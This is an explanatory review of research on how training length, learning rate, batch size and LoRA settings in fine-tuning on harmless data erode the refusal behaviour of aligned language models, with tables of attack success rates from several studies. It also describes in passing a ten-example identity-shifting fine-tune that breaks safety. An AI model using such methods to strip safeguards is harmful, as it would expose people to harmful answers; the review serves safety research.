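# How training length and learning rate affect refusal loss when language models are fine-tuned on harmless data

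## Refusal, harmless training data and the measure of dose

Benign fine-tuning is the further training of an aligned language model, one already taught to decline harmful requests, on data that contain nothing harmful, such as general instructions, mathematics problems or a company's support tickets. The aim is usually to make the model better at one job, but as a side effect the model may afterwards answer requests it used to refuse. Researchers who study this often vary the amount of training, which is like a dose in medicine, with the fall in refusals as the response. Training less can preserve most of the model's safety if refusals fall only slightly at low doses, but it will not help much if they fall in the first minutes of training.

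### How a model comes to refuse

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. After pre-training on a huge body of text, the model can continue almost anything, including answers to harmful requests. It learns to refuse such requests in a later stage called alignment.

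The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is to pair harmful requests with refusals, mix the pairs into ordinary instruction data and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes this method, in which the refusal pairs can be a small fraction of the mixture. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses a small version with 80 harmful requests, each paired with one of eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions with normal answers.

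Commercial developers do more. In Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023), the model first imitates safe answers, then goes through reinforcement learning, with a second model's safety scores as the reward. Finally, in "context distillation", it answers prompts that begin with a safety reminder and is trained on those answers with the reminder removed from the prompts. Developers can also train a model on written-out reasoning that justifies the decision to refuse, or on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation). *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares both with plain imitation.

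*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out that outsiders rarely know how a released model was trained, and that released models differ widely in how often they refuse before anyone fine-tunes them. A curve of refusal against dose therefore needs a baseline measured on the same model before fine-tuning.

### What harmless data do to it

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt x and a desired answer y. For each pair the training program computes the cross-entropy loss:

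loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

To compute the loss, the training program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in the answer, and adds up the results. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. The program then calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

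Benign fine-tuning includes no harmful requests, and no term in the training loss rewards or penalises refusals. Any change in refusals occurs because the model processes harmless and harmful requests with the same weights, so training on one kind affects its responses to the other. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) opened the subject with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which tested Llama-2-7b-Chat after a single pass through a public set of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly.

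Studies of this effect count different things. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share whose answer is unsafe. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, write it, for K requests h₁ … h_K, as

ASR = (1/K) Σᵢ S(answer to hᵢ)

where S is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The word "attack" misleads a little, since the requests are often plain, with no trick in them.

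S comes from what researchers call a judge, which is either a list of stock phrases such as "I cannot" or another language model with a scoring guide. A phrase list counts every answer without a stock refusal as unsafe, so the ASR is 100% minus the measured refusal rate. With a judge model, the ASR can differ from that figure, because an answer that neither refuses nor helps counts as safe. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that a judge model labels harmful, whether or not the tested model refused (Qi and colleagues count only answers with the top score, 5 out of 5). Judges make mistakes, and *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that phrase lists undercount refusals, particularly on fine-tuned models.

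### Counting the dose

Training does not run through all the data before it changes anything. The program takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and updates the weights once. That update is a step, the number of examples behind it is the batch size, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. So

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

When memory is limited, the program can add up gradients over several small batches before each update, which is called gradient accumulation. The batch size in the formula is then the small batch size multiplied by the number of batches accumulated. The miniature refusal recipe above uses 160 examples, three epochs, batches of 2 and accumulation over 4 batches, which makes 60 steps.

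The learning rate, η, sets how far each step moves the weights. It seldom stays constant. A learning-rate schedule typically raises it from near zero over a few warm-up steps and then lowers it, in a straight line or along a cosine curve, towards zero at the end. A natural measure of dose is therefore the sum of the learning rate over all steps:

dose ≈ η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

where T is the number of steps. At a constant rate this is η × T. A straight-line or cosine decay to zero halves it, so two runs with the same peak rate and the same number of steps can differ by a factor of two. The measure comes from research on pre-training, where Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, describe it as the area under the schedule and as an approximation to the total movement of the weights.

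The table below assumes a constant learning rate of 0.00002 and a set of 14,400 examples, about the size of the Dolly set used by Kim and colleagues. The middle columns follow from the two formulas, and the last column includes a correction explained later.

| Epochs | Batch size | Steps | Rate × steps | Rate × √steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 900 | 0.0180 | 0.00060 |
| 1 | 64 | 225 | 0.0045 | 0.00030 |
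| 5 | 256 | 281 | 0.0056 | 0.00034 |

The model in the bottom row saw every example five times but received fewer than a third as many updates as the model in the top row, which saw each example once. An epoch count alone does not determine the dose, so readers cannot tell how much training took place if a paper reports "three epochs" but omits the batch size.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on which weights are trained. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA, where BA is multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

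The learning rate in a LoRA run applies to B and A, not to W, so the summed rate can't be compared with that of full fine-tuning. The 60-step refusal recipe is a LoRA run with a peak rate of 0.0002, so its summed rate of roughly 0.006 isn't comparable to the bottom row of the table, even though the two numbers are nearly the same.

The sum also doesn't account for the length of the answers. This matters for reasoning fine-tuning, which is supervised training on solutions with a long chain of thought, the intermediate working before the answer. A step on such solutions may average over many times more tokens than a step on short replies, but both count as one step.

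### Why the sum is only rough

Even when the model, data and method are the same, the summed learning rate is a better measure of how far the weights could have moved than of how far they actually moved.

Part of the reason is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. In plain stochastic gradient descent, the update is the learning rate times the gradient, so a steep loss produces large updates. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves the weight by η × m/√v. Multiplying every gradient by ten multiplies both m and √v by ten, so the update stays the same. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) shows that the learning rate roughly bounds each update whatever the size of the gradients. Under Adam, the summed learning rate therefore roughly limits how far any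 single weight can move, to 0.018 in the 900-step run. Plain gradient descent has no such limit, so the same summed rate can be a different dose under the two optimisers.

Each step also changes the model less as training goes on. For a target token to which the model gives probability p, the gradient on the model's raw score is p − 1, so its size drops from 0.5 to 0.1 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. For plain gradient descent, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on how much a single step can make a model forget. The bound is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss, so at a fixed learning rate it halves when the loss falls to a quarter. Adam's division by √v removes much of this shrinkage, but not all. Near a minimum, the gradients from different batches point in different directions, so m falls relative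 to √v and the steps get smaller. A fifth epoch on examples the model already predicts well probably adds less to the dose than the first epoch did, though the sum counts them equally.

Successive updates can also partly cancel out. *A Walk with SGD* (2018) describes the weights as bouncing between the walls of a valley in the loss surface, with each gradient partly opposed to the one before. The summed learning rate tracks the length of this path, but a model's behaviour depends on where the path ends. *Adaptive Gradient Method with Resilience and Momentum* (2020) proposes a direct measure of this cancellation, which divides each parameter's path length by its net displacement.

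*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two limiting cases for Adam. A weight's displacement grows as η × T if its successive updates share a sign, but only as η × √T if the signs fluctuate at random. The 900-step run in the table therefore has 3.2 times the dose of the 281-step run in the first case and 1.8 times in the second. Real runs presumably fall between these cases, at a point that depends on batch size. A gradient averaged over 16 examples has four times the standard deviation of one averaged over 256, so more of the small-batch run's movement should cancel out.

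Training at a lower learning rate for proportionally more steps does not always give the same result. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) find that the two are interchangeable only as the learning rate becomes low, when training approaches a smooth, continuous path. At higher rates, large updates reach weights that many small updates would not.

The sum is still useful for putting runs in a sensible order when they share a model, dataset, optimiser and method, and for catching the gross errors that relying on epoch counts can cause. If the weights were saved, the distance between the starting and final weights is a better guide to how far the model moved.

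### Shapes of the curve

Measuring the refusal rate of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals during training, shows how refusal changes with dose. The shape of that curve matters for early stopping, which means ending training, or choosing a checkpoint, before the planned end. Measurements taken only before and after training are not enough to determine the shape.

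When refusal declines gradually, each additional training step reduces it by about the same amount. Any amount of training therefore causes some loss, but there is no point at which refusal suddenly collapses. Training is worth continuing only while the gain on the task justifies the lost refusals. Since task gains usually taper off, the best stopping point will tend to come well before the end of the run.

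A threshold curve stays flat and then drops. Kim and colleagues, following earlier work, describe a safety basin, the region of weight space around an aligned model in which it still refuses. If the basin has a sharp edge, a training run that crosses it would produce a threshold curve. Stopping before the edge would then preserve almost all of the model's refusal behavior, but the developer has to know where the edge is and leave some margin, because a run with a different random ordering of the data may reach it sooner. Checkpoints also need to be close together, since checkpoints saved every 500 steps can locate the drop only to within 500 steps.

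The refusal rate is an average over hundreds of requests, so it can fall gradually as the dose rises even if each request flips abruptly from refusal to compliance, as long as different requests flip at different doses.

In a saturating curve, the refusal rate drops steeply at the start and then levels off, with most of the damage done before the model has learned much of its task. Stopping halfway would therefore preserve almost no more refusal than training to the end. A developer who accepts the initial drop may as well finish the run and get the full benefit of training, while one who does not must change something else, such as the learning rate or the data. The choice of horizontal axis alone can also produce this shape. Under a linear decay to zero, the first half of the steps contains three quarters of the summed learning rate, so a refusal rate that falls in proportion to the summed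 learning rate will flatten out when plotted against steps.

A curve that falls and then recovers is the awkward case. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how this can happen to stored facts. Training on new facts first shifts the model's internal representations of the old ones in a common direction, which hides the old facts without erasing them. Once the model has learned the new facts, its normalisation layers, which rescale those representations, reverse the shift. The old facts then come back, before a slower, lasting erosion sets in.

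The mechanism may not carry over to refusal, which is not a stored fact. If it did, stopping early could be the worst choice, because the run might end when refusal is at its lowest. A developer who checked safety only once, halfway through, would then abandon a run that was about to improve. A recovery should also be checked when it is measured by the attack success rate (ASR) from a judge model, because a model that can no longer write a usable answer scores as safe, just as a model that refuses does.

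## Experiments that vary the learning rate

The first tests by Qi and colleagues used one epoch of full fine-tuning, with the batch size (128) and learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁵) recommended in the official Llama-2 recipe. They first removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a developer who takes no safety precautions. They also connected the model to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains 80,000 pairs of images and instructions, after which the harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 18.8%.

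One epoch took about 114 steps on Dolly, 390 on Alpaca and 625 on LLaVA-Instruct. The final harmfulness rates (12.1%, 16.1% and 18.8%) follow the same order, but the datasets also differ in content, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of training. That requires changing the training settings while keeping the data the same.

### Eight runs on Alpaca

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch at two learning rates and four batch sizes, and had GPT-4 judge the models' answers to 330 harmful requests. The table gives the harmfulness rate after each run. The rate was 0.3% before training.

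| Batch size | Steps (approx.) | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,570 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate 2.5-fold roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gave the model eight times as many updates, yet the harmfulness rate rose by less than half. With 330 requests, sampling error alone is 2 or 3 percentage points, so the slight reversal between batch sizes 64 and 128 is probably noise.

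The summed learning rate ranks some of these runs in the wrong order. The run at the higher rate with a batch size of 128 has a sum of about 0.02 and ended at 34.2%, while the run at the lower rate with a batch size of 16 has a sum of about 0.06 and ended at only 23.6%. Multiplying the rate by the square root of the number of steps, which allows for updates that cancel out, still ranks the second run slightly higher. Large steps therefore seem to do more damage than the same amount of training in small steps. This fits the finding of Marek and colleagues that high learning rates reach weights that many small updates would not. Alternatively, the later steps of the long run may have added little because the model had already learned most of what it could from Alpaca.

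Qi and colleagues suggest that high learning rates and small batches make the updates larger and less stable. But they did not measure how well each of the eight models had learned Alpaca. If the models trained at 5 × 10⁻⁵ learned it better, the extra harm might have come with that improvement, and a lower rate would help only because the model learned less.

### Kim and colleagues' search for better settings

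Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly at learning rates of 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁵, with batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256, and with gradient accumulation over 1, 5, 10 and 20 batches. On a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, they used lower rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and batch sizes of 16 and 32. They gave the runs with lower learning rates extra epochs, so that a low rate would not simply mean less learning.

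Each model's safety was measured with the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a public test set, and a list of refusal phrases. Usefulness was measured with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that GPT-4o scores out of 10. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced the attack success rate, while MT-Bench scores stayed similar. Learning rate mattered most on Llama-2, where results varied by up to 60% across learning rates, compared with 20% across batch sizes and 15% across accumulation settings.

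With the best settings they found, the ASR after training on Dolly fell from 15.96% (83 of the 520 requests) to 4.62% (24 requests). After training on Alpaca, it fell from 18.46% to 8.08%. They repeated the Dolly comparison on Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-3B, and also tested harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of elaborately disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts that resemble them.

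| Model, trained on Dolly | ASR, default | ASR, tuned | Harmless prompts, default | Harmless prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.96% | 4.62% | 80.48 | 74.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.46% | 13.27% | 88.57 | 80.00 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.04% | 18.27% | 82.86 | 77.62 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that poor optimisation causes most of the safety loss, and that there is no inherent trade-off between learning a task and staying safe. Several results support this. Better settings cut the measured ASR by 56% to 79% without any safety data. The MT-Bench score of the Llama-2 model trained on Dolly rose slightly, from 4.46 to 4.89, and all three models in the table did better on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The safety improvement also held on a separate set of unsafe instructions, where the ASR fell from 30.6% to 6.2% for Qwen and from 14.9% to 2.0% for Phi.

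### How much does poor optimisation explain?

The size of the improvement depends on the default run it is measured against, and that run trained the model heavily. Kim and colleagues describe their default as the setting Qi and colleagues used, but they trained with 8 examples on each of two processors. This makes a batch of 16 instead of 128, and so about eight times as many updates per epoch.

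The figures of about 16% in the two papers are less comparable than they look. The 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found after training on Alpaca is the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst possible score, on their own set of requests. They also tested the same model on AdvBench with a phrase list, as Kim and colleagues did, and got an ASR of 5.2%. So the recommended recipe of 2023 gave a lower ASR than the tuned run two years later (8.08%). The phrase lists and system prompts may differ, so the three-point gap is only weak evidence of a real difference. But on this measure tuning did no better than the settings that first revealed the problem, and at those settings GPT-4 still judged about one answer in six to be fully harmful.

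MT-Bench is also a poor check on whether a model trained at a low learning rate has learned as much as one trained at a high rate. Qi and colleagues note that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 6.27 on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the score of any Dolly or Alpaca model that Kim and colleagues trained. The leaderboard used an earlier judge, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but fine-tuning on these data seems to lower the MT-Bench score. If so, a model that trains less would keep a higher score because it has changed less, and a learning rate of zero would look ideal on both measures.

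Extra epochs only partly solve this. On Llama-3.2-1B, five epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁸ have a summed learning rate one twentieth that of a single epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁶. The MT-Bench scores are also noisy or inconsistently reported. Two tables in the paper list the same ASR for the default Dolly run but different MT-Bench scores, 3.88 and 4.46, and that difference is larger than the gain from tuning. MT-Bench mostly measures conversation quality, so a stable score is weak evidence of whether a model has kept or gained the ability to solve hard problems.

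All three tuned models scored between 5 and 9 points lower than the default runs on the harmless prompts, a drop that did not show up on MT-Bench. For Llama-2, tuning cut the ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests by 8.65 points, from 57.50% to 48.85%, and cut the score on the harmless lookalikes by 5.72 points. Some of the gain in safety may therefore come from the model being more cautious with anything that looks suspicious, rather than from it keeping its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

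Some refusal loss also remained. Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% on AdvBench for Llama-2-7B-Chat before any fine-tuning, so 4.62% and 8.08% reflect real losses. Kim and colleagues give no score from before training for Qwen and Phi, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining 13.27% and 18.27% was there from the start. They found the best settings by trial and error, which they call costly, and do not report what those settings were. If they chose them by ASR on the same 520 requests, the published ASRs are somewhat too low, because the lowest of many noisy results tends to be partly luck.

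The training data also matter. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, the ASR was 0.0%, and with 50,000 examples it was 0.19%, without any improvement to the optimiser. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca with answers that the models had written themselves. These models became much less harmful than models trained on the original answers, although the training process was the same. The paper concludes that new content causes the damage. The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of content from the effect of how far the weights move, because a model already gives high probability to its own answers, so the gradients are small and the weights probably move less in any consistent direction. It does show that the same learning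 rate and number of steps can be harmless on one dataset and harmful on another.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) defends the older view that task performance and safety really do conflict. It finds that the gradients that would improve task performance often point in opposing directions to those that would preserve safety. A lower learning rate shortens each step without improving its direction, so a model might lose its refusals more slowly but still lose just as many by the time it has learned the task. However, the paper also proposes removing the conflicting part of each gradient, and reports that this maintains task performance and recovers nearly all of the safety. If so, both sides are partly right, because the conflict occurs in plain fine-tuning but is not inherent to the task.

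The sweeps are strong evidence that aggressive training settings cause a large and avoidable share of the refusal loss. They don't establish that poor optimisation is the main cause, or that a well-chosen learning rate can preserve refusals without reducing what the models learn from fine-tuning. Establishing this would require a better measure of what they learned.

### Why learning rate and batch size are hard to separate

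A change of batch size is also a change of dose. Suppose a program takes k small batches with gradients g₁ to g_k. In plain gradient descent, k separate steps at learning rate η change the weights by about

−η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)

provided the gradients do not change much along the way. If the program combines the k batches into one, it averages the gradients and takes a single step at some rate η′:

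−(η′ / k) (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)

When the batch size is multiplied by k, the weights move about as far per epoch as before if the learning rate is also multiplied by k (η′ = kη). If the learning rate stays the same, a batch eight times as large therefore moves the weights about an eighth as far per epoch, which is roughly the effect of keeping the batch size fixed and cutting the learning rate to an eighth.

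Under Adam, k steps on small batches move a weight between √k and k times as far as one step on the combined batch, depending on how much those steps cancel out. So when Kim and colleagues raised the batch size from 16 to 256, they cut the distance the weights could travel per epoch by a factor of between 4 and 16. Their longest runs in that sweep lasted five epochs, which may or may not have made up the difference.

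Gradient accumulation is a way of enlarging the batch, so the sweeps of batch size and accumulation are in effect the same experiment. Their results agree, but they don't count as two separate pieces of evidence that stable training protects refusals.

Large batches also have less noisy gradients, which might affect refusal loss. To test the effect of noise alone, a researcher would change only the batch size and keep the learning rate, schedule and number of steps fixed. The large-batch run would then process more examples, either by repeating them or by drawing on a bigger dataset.

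*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports results for fine-tuning on 100 examples from Dolly, chosen because they are unusually damaging to safety. Harmfulness tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20, so smaller batches may not always be worse. The effect of learning rate was more predictable. Harmfulness climbed to a plateau above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the paper recommends a more conservative rate as a simple precaution. Because of this plateau, a sweep limited to high rates could show almost no effect of learning rate, even if a lower rate would help a great deal. The 5 × 10⁻⁵ threshold may not apply to ordinary data, since these examples were selected for the harm they do.

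### LoRA and newer models

Most of the recent work uses LoRA, usually at higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained with LoRA for one epoch on Alpaca, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 16, and the harmfulness rate reached 25.2%. They compared this with 16.1% from full fine-tuning, but that run used a batch size of 128. The full fine-tuning run with a batch size of 16 reached 23.6%, almost the same as the LoRA run, although LoRA's learning rate was five times as high.

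Kim and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On Dolly, their LoRA run had an ASR of 3.72%, against 15.96% for the default full run and 4.62% for the tuned one. They attribute this to LoRA's smaller changes to the weights, but do not give the LoRA run's learning rate. The two results are compatible if LoRA's effect on safety depends on how hard the developer trains the model. The LoRA model also showed the familiar drop on harmless prompts, scoring 73.33 against 80.48 for the default run.

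Training settings vary widely between studies. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) trains for three epochs at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 5. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains on 1,000 examples for 300 steps, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 4. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) trains on Dolly for one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate in *Unforgotten Safety*.

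Even these numbers are not directly comparable, because LoRA also applies a scaling factor, normally α/r, where r is the rank and α is a chosen constant. *Unforgotten Safety* uses a factor of 4/8, or 0.5, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* uses 16/128, or 0.125. The second study's learning rate is ten times as high, but its scaling factor is a quarter as large. Its higher rank counteracts the smaller factor, since more terms contribute to each weight. Comparing doses across LoRA papers therefore requires the rank and α as well as the learning rate.

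LoRA fine-tuning at a high learning rate also affects newer models. After one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁴, average harmfulness on StrongREJECT, which is scored from 0 to 1, was 0.300 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B. The paper describes these as substantial increases. But it trained each model at only one learning rate, so the results show that the effect persists, but not how steeply it depends on the rate. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) varies the learning rate on five recent models, from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ in one of its tests, but it uses harmful training data, so learning the task is the same as losing the refusals.

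### Matching runs on task performance

A fairer sweep would compare refusal rates only between models that have learned the task equally well. The researcher would choose a task with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics problems, and set a target score on problems kept out of training. They would then train the same model at several learning rates, save checkpoints often, and measure the refusal rate of the first checkpoint in each run that reaches the target.

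Suppose runs at 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ both reach 70% on the held-out problems. If the two checkpoints refuse equally often, the learning rate changed only how quickly the model moved along a fixed trade-off between learning and safety. If the run at 10⁻⁵ refuses more, better optimisation has preserved safety without lowering the task score. Repeating the comparison at several target scores would give a curve of refusal against task performance for each learning rate and show whether the curves coincide.

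A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not been through the final low-rate phase of the schedule, which could distort the comparison. Either all runs should use a constant rate, or each should have a schedule that ends near the target. The researcher should repeat every run with different random orderings of the data, and choose settings on one set of harmful requests but report results on another. The researcher should also report any very low rate that never reaches the target, because such a run can look safe simply by having learned too little.

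*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in one test on GPT-4o, a lower learning rate kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment. The paper studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow, bad examples, so the figures don't carry over to harmless data. Still, reporting both measures is much more informative than reporting only a fall in attack success rate (ASR).

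*Learning to Stay Safe* trained five models on GSM8K, a harmless dataset of primary-school word problems, using LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 8 for 20 epochs. The attack success rate rose from 0.33% to 12.33% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.35% to 29.00% for Phi-3.5-mini. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell for four of the five models, including Llama-3.1-8B (from 79.38% to 73.62%) and Phi-3.5-mini (from 86.66% to 65.81%).

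The same paper tested a method that pulls a model's outputs back towards those of the original, and pulls harder when a safety signal indicates risk. All five models then had higher accuracy and a lower ASR than with plain fine-tuning. So plain fine-tuning at these settings gave up more safety than necessary for the accuracy it reached, as Kim and colleagues would predict. A lower learning rate might not have done as well, because the method adds information about safety that a learning rate cannot supply. Most of the models were also still less accurate than before training, so their developers would have done best not to fine-tune them.

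In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings by task performance, as a developer would. They trained four models with LoRA, varying the rank, the layers and the number of epochs, and kept the most accurate checkpoint. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 45.94% to 68.46% and its harmfulness rate rose from 5.11% to 6.93%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 44.43% to 76.80% and its harmfulness rate from 6.80% to 7.03%. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness rate fell from 27.01% to 8.46%.

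These small changes support the view that competent fine-tuning need not do much damage, at least on mathematics. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues match each model to its own best accuracy, not to a common target, and a model could refuse less often without its harmfulness rate changing much. The two studies also report very different scores for Llama-3.1-8B before training, 45.94% of GSM8K problems solved in one and 79.38% in the other, presumably because they prompted the model and extracted its answers differently. Fine-tuning can raise a low starting score just by teaching the expected answer format, and a few hundred steps at a low learning rate may be enough for that. A matched sweep therefore needs a starting score that already reflects what the model can do, or improvements in formatting will be mistaken for gains in mathematics from gentle training.

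## Experiments that vary the number of epochs

Results from varying the number of epochs on harmless data conflict, even on whether further training makes unsafe answers more or less common. Some researchers find that unsafe answers keep increasing for 20 epochs. Others find little change after the first epoch, or an early increase followed by a decrease. In principle, these experiments should be easier to interpret than those that vary the learning rate, because adding epochs increases the amount of training without changing the learning rate, the batch size or the data.

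Researchers can vary the number of epochs either by saving a checkpoint after every epoch of one long run or by starting a separate run for each number of epochs. The two methods can give different results if the learning rate decays, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is saved before the decay finishes.

### Steady loss on mathematics and code

The longest runs are in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, which fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion weights for 20 epochs. The mathematics data were the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, and the code data were 77,577 plain-language questions, each paired with an SQL query. The paper reports a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. For the safety test, the models answered harmful requests collected by Qi and colleagues, and a classifier model labelled the answers. The table gives the ASR under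 plain fine-tuning.

| Model and data | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% |

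All six rows rise at every measurement. (Another table gives 21.8% instead of 27.0% for Qwen after five epochs of code, but the row rises with either figure.) The paper also tests four defences that add safety examples to the training. Nine of the 24 defence rows for mathematics and code fall at first, although the paper describes ASR as rising monotonically with the defences too. For example, Mistral trained on mathematics with a defence called DeepAlign went from 23.6% to 17.0% after five epochs, then climbed to 22.4% and 28.3%. All nine rows belong to Mistral and Qwen, which gave more unsafe answers at the start, so there were more for the added refusals to prevent. By epoch 20, all nine had risen above their starting values.

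Under plain fine-tuning, the per-epoch increase in ASR varies considerably. On code, Llama's ASR rose by 5.4 percentage points per epoch up to epoch 5, but by only 0.9 points per epoch between epochs 10 and 20, which resembles a saturating curve. On mathematics, Qwen's increase accelerated from 0.5 to 1.2 points per epoch. Some of the smaller changes could be noise. For example, Llama's increase on mathematics between epochs 5 and 10 amounts to about six of 330 requests. The table has no measurements before epoch 5, so it would not show an early peak followed by a partial recovery.

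Both harmless datasets raised the attack success rate (ASR) far less than harmful data did. After five epochs on 100 harmful examples (about ten updates at this batch size), all three models had an ASR above 95%. Five epochs on the mathematics data took about 580 updates but raised the ASR by only 2 to 6 points.

Mathematics also did less damage per epoch than code, but an epoch of code has about ten times as many updates. Twenty epochs of mathematics take roughly 2,300 updates, and five epochs of code take roughly 6,100. Mistral and Qwen reached 42.0% and 31.6% after the 20 epochs of mathematics, compared with 34.5% and 27.0% after five epochs of code. Mathematics therefore did more damage to these two models with fewer than half as many updates. Only Llama lost more safety on code. The mathematics runs repeated each example 20 times instead of five, which may partly explain the greater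 damage to Mistral and Qwen.

The paper attributes the steady loss to the conflict it found between task gradients and safety gradients. During Llama's training, the similarity between the two oscillated around zero and was often negative. Such a weak, intermittent conflict would do damage slowly, over many updates, which fits the gradual rise on mathematics. But it does not explain why other researchers found almost no further loss after the first epoch.

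### Little change after the first epoch

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca for one, three and five epochs. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat with the official recipe from their first tests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where they could control only the number of epochs. The table gives the harmfulness rate.

| Model | Before | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
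| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% |

All of the increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and nearly all of it for Llama-2, came in the first epoch. Llama-2's later decline was about ten requests out of 330, not much more than sampling error. GPT-3.5 Turbo's decline was about 29 requests, which is harder to explain by the choice of requests, though a second training run might still give a different result.

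One epoch of Alpaca is about 390 updates, so these measurements don't show how quickly refusal loss happened within the first epoch. It can happen very quickly. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on ten examples they had written, which contained no harmful content but taught the model to take on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". With a batch size of 10, each epoch was a single update. The model's harmfulness rate was 54.2% after three updates, 72.1% after five and 68.2% after ten. Ordinary data should act more slowly, because these examples were designed to break the model's safety. But even when harmfulness looks flat from epoch 1 onwards, it may have risen steeply before that first measurement.

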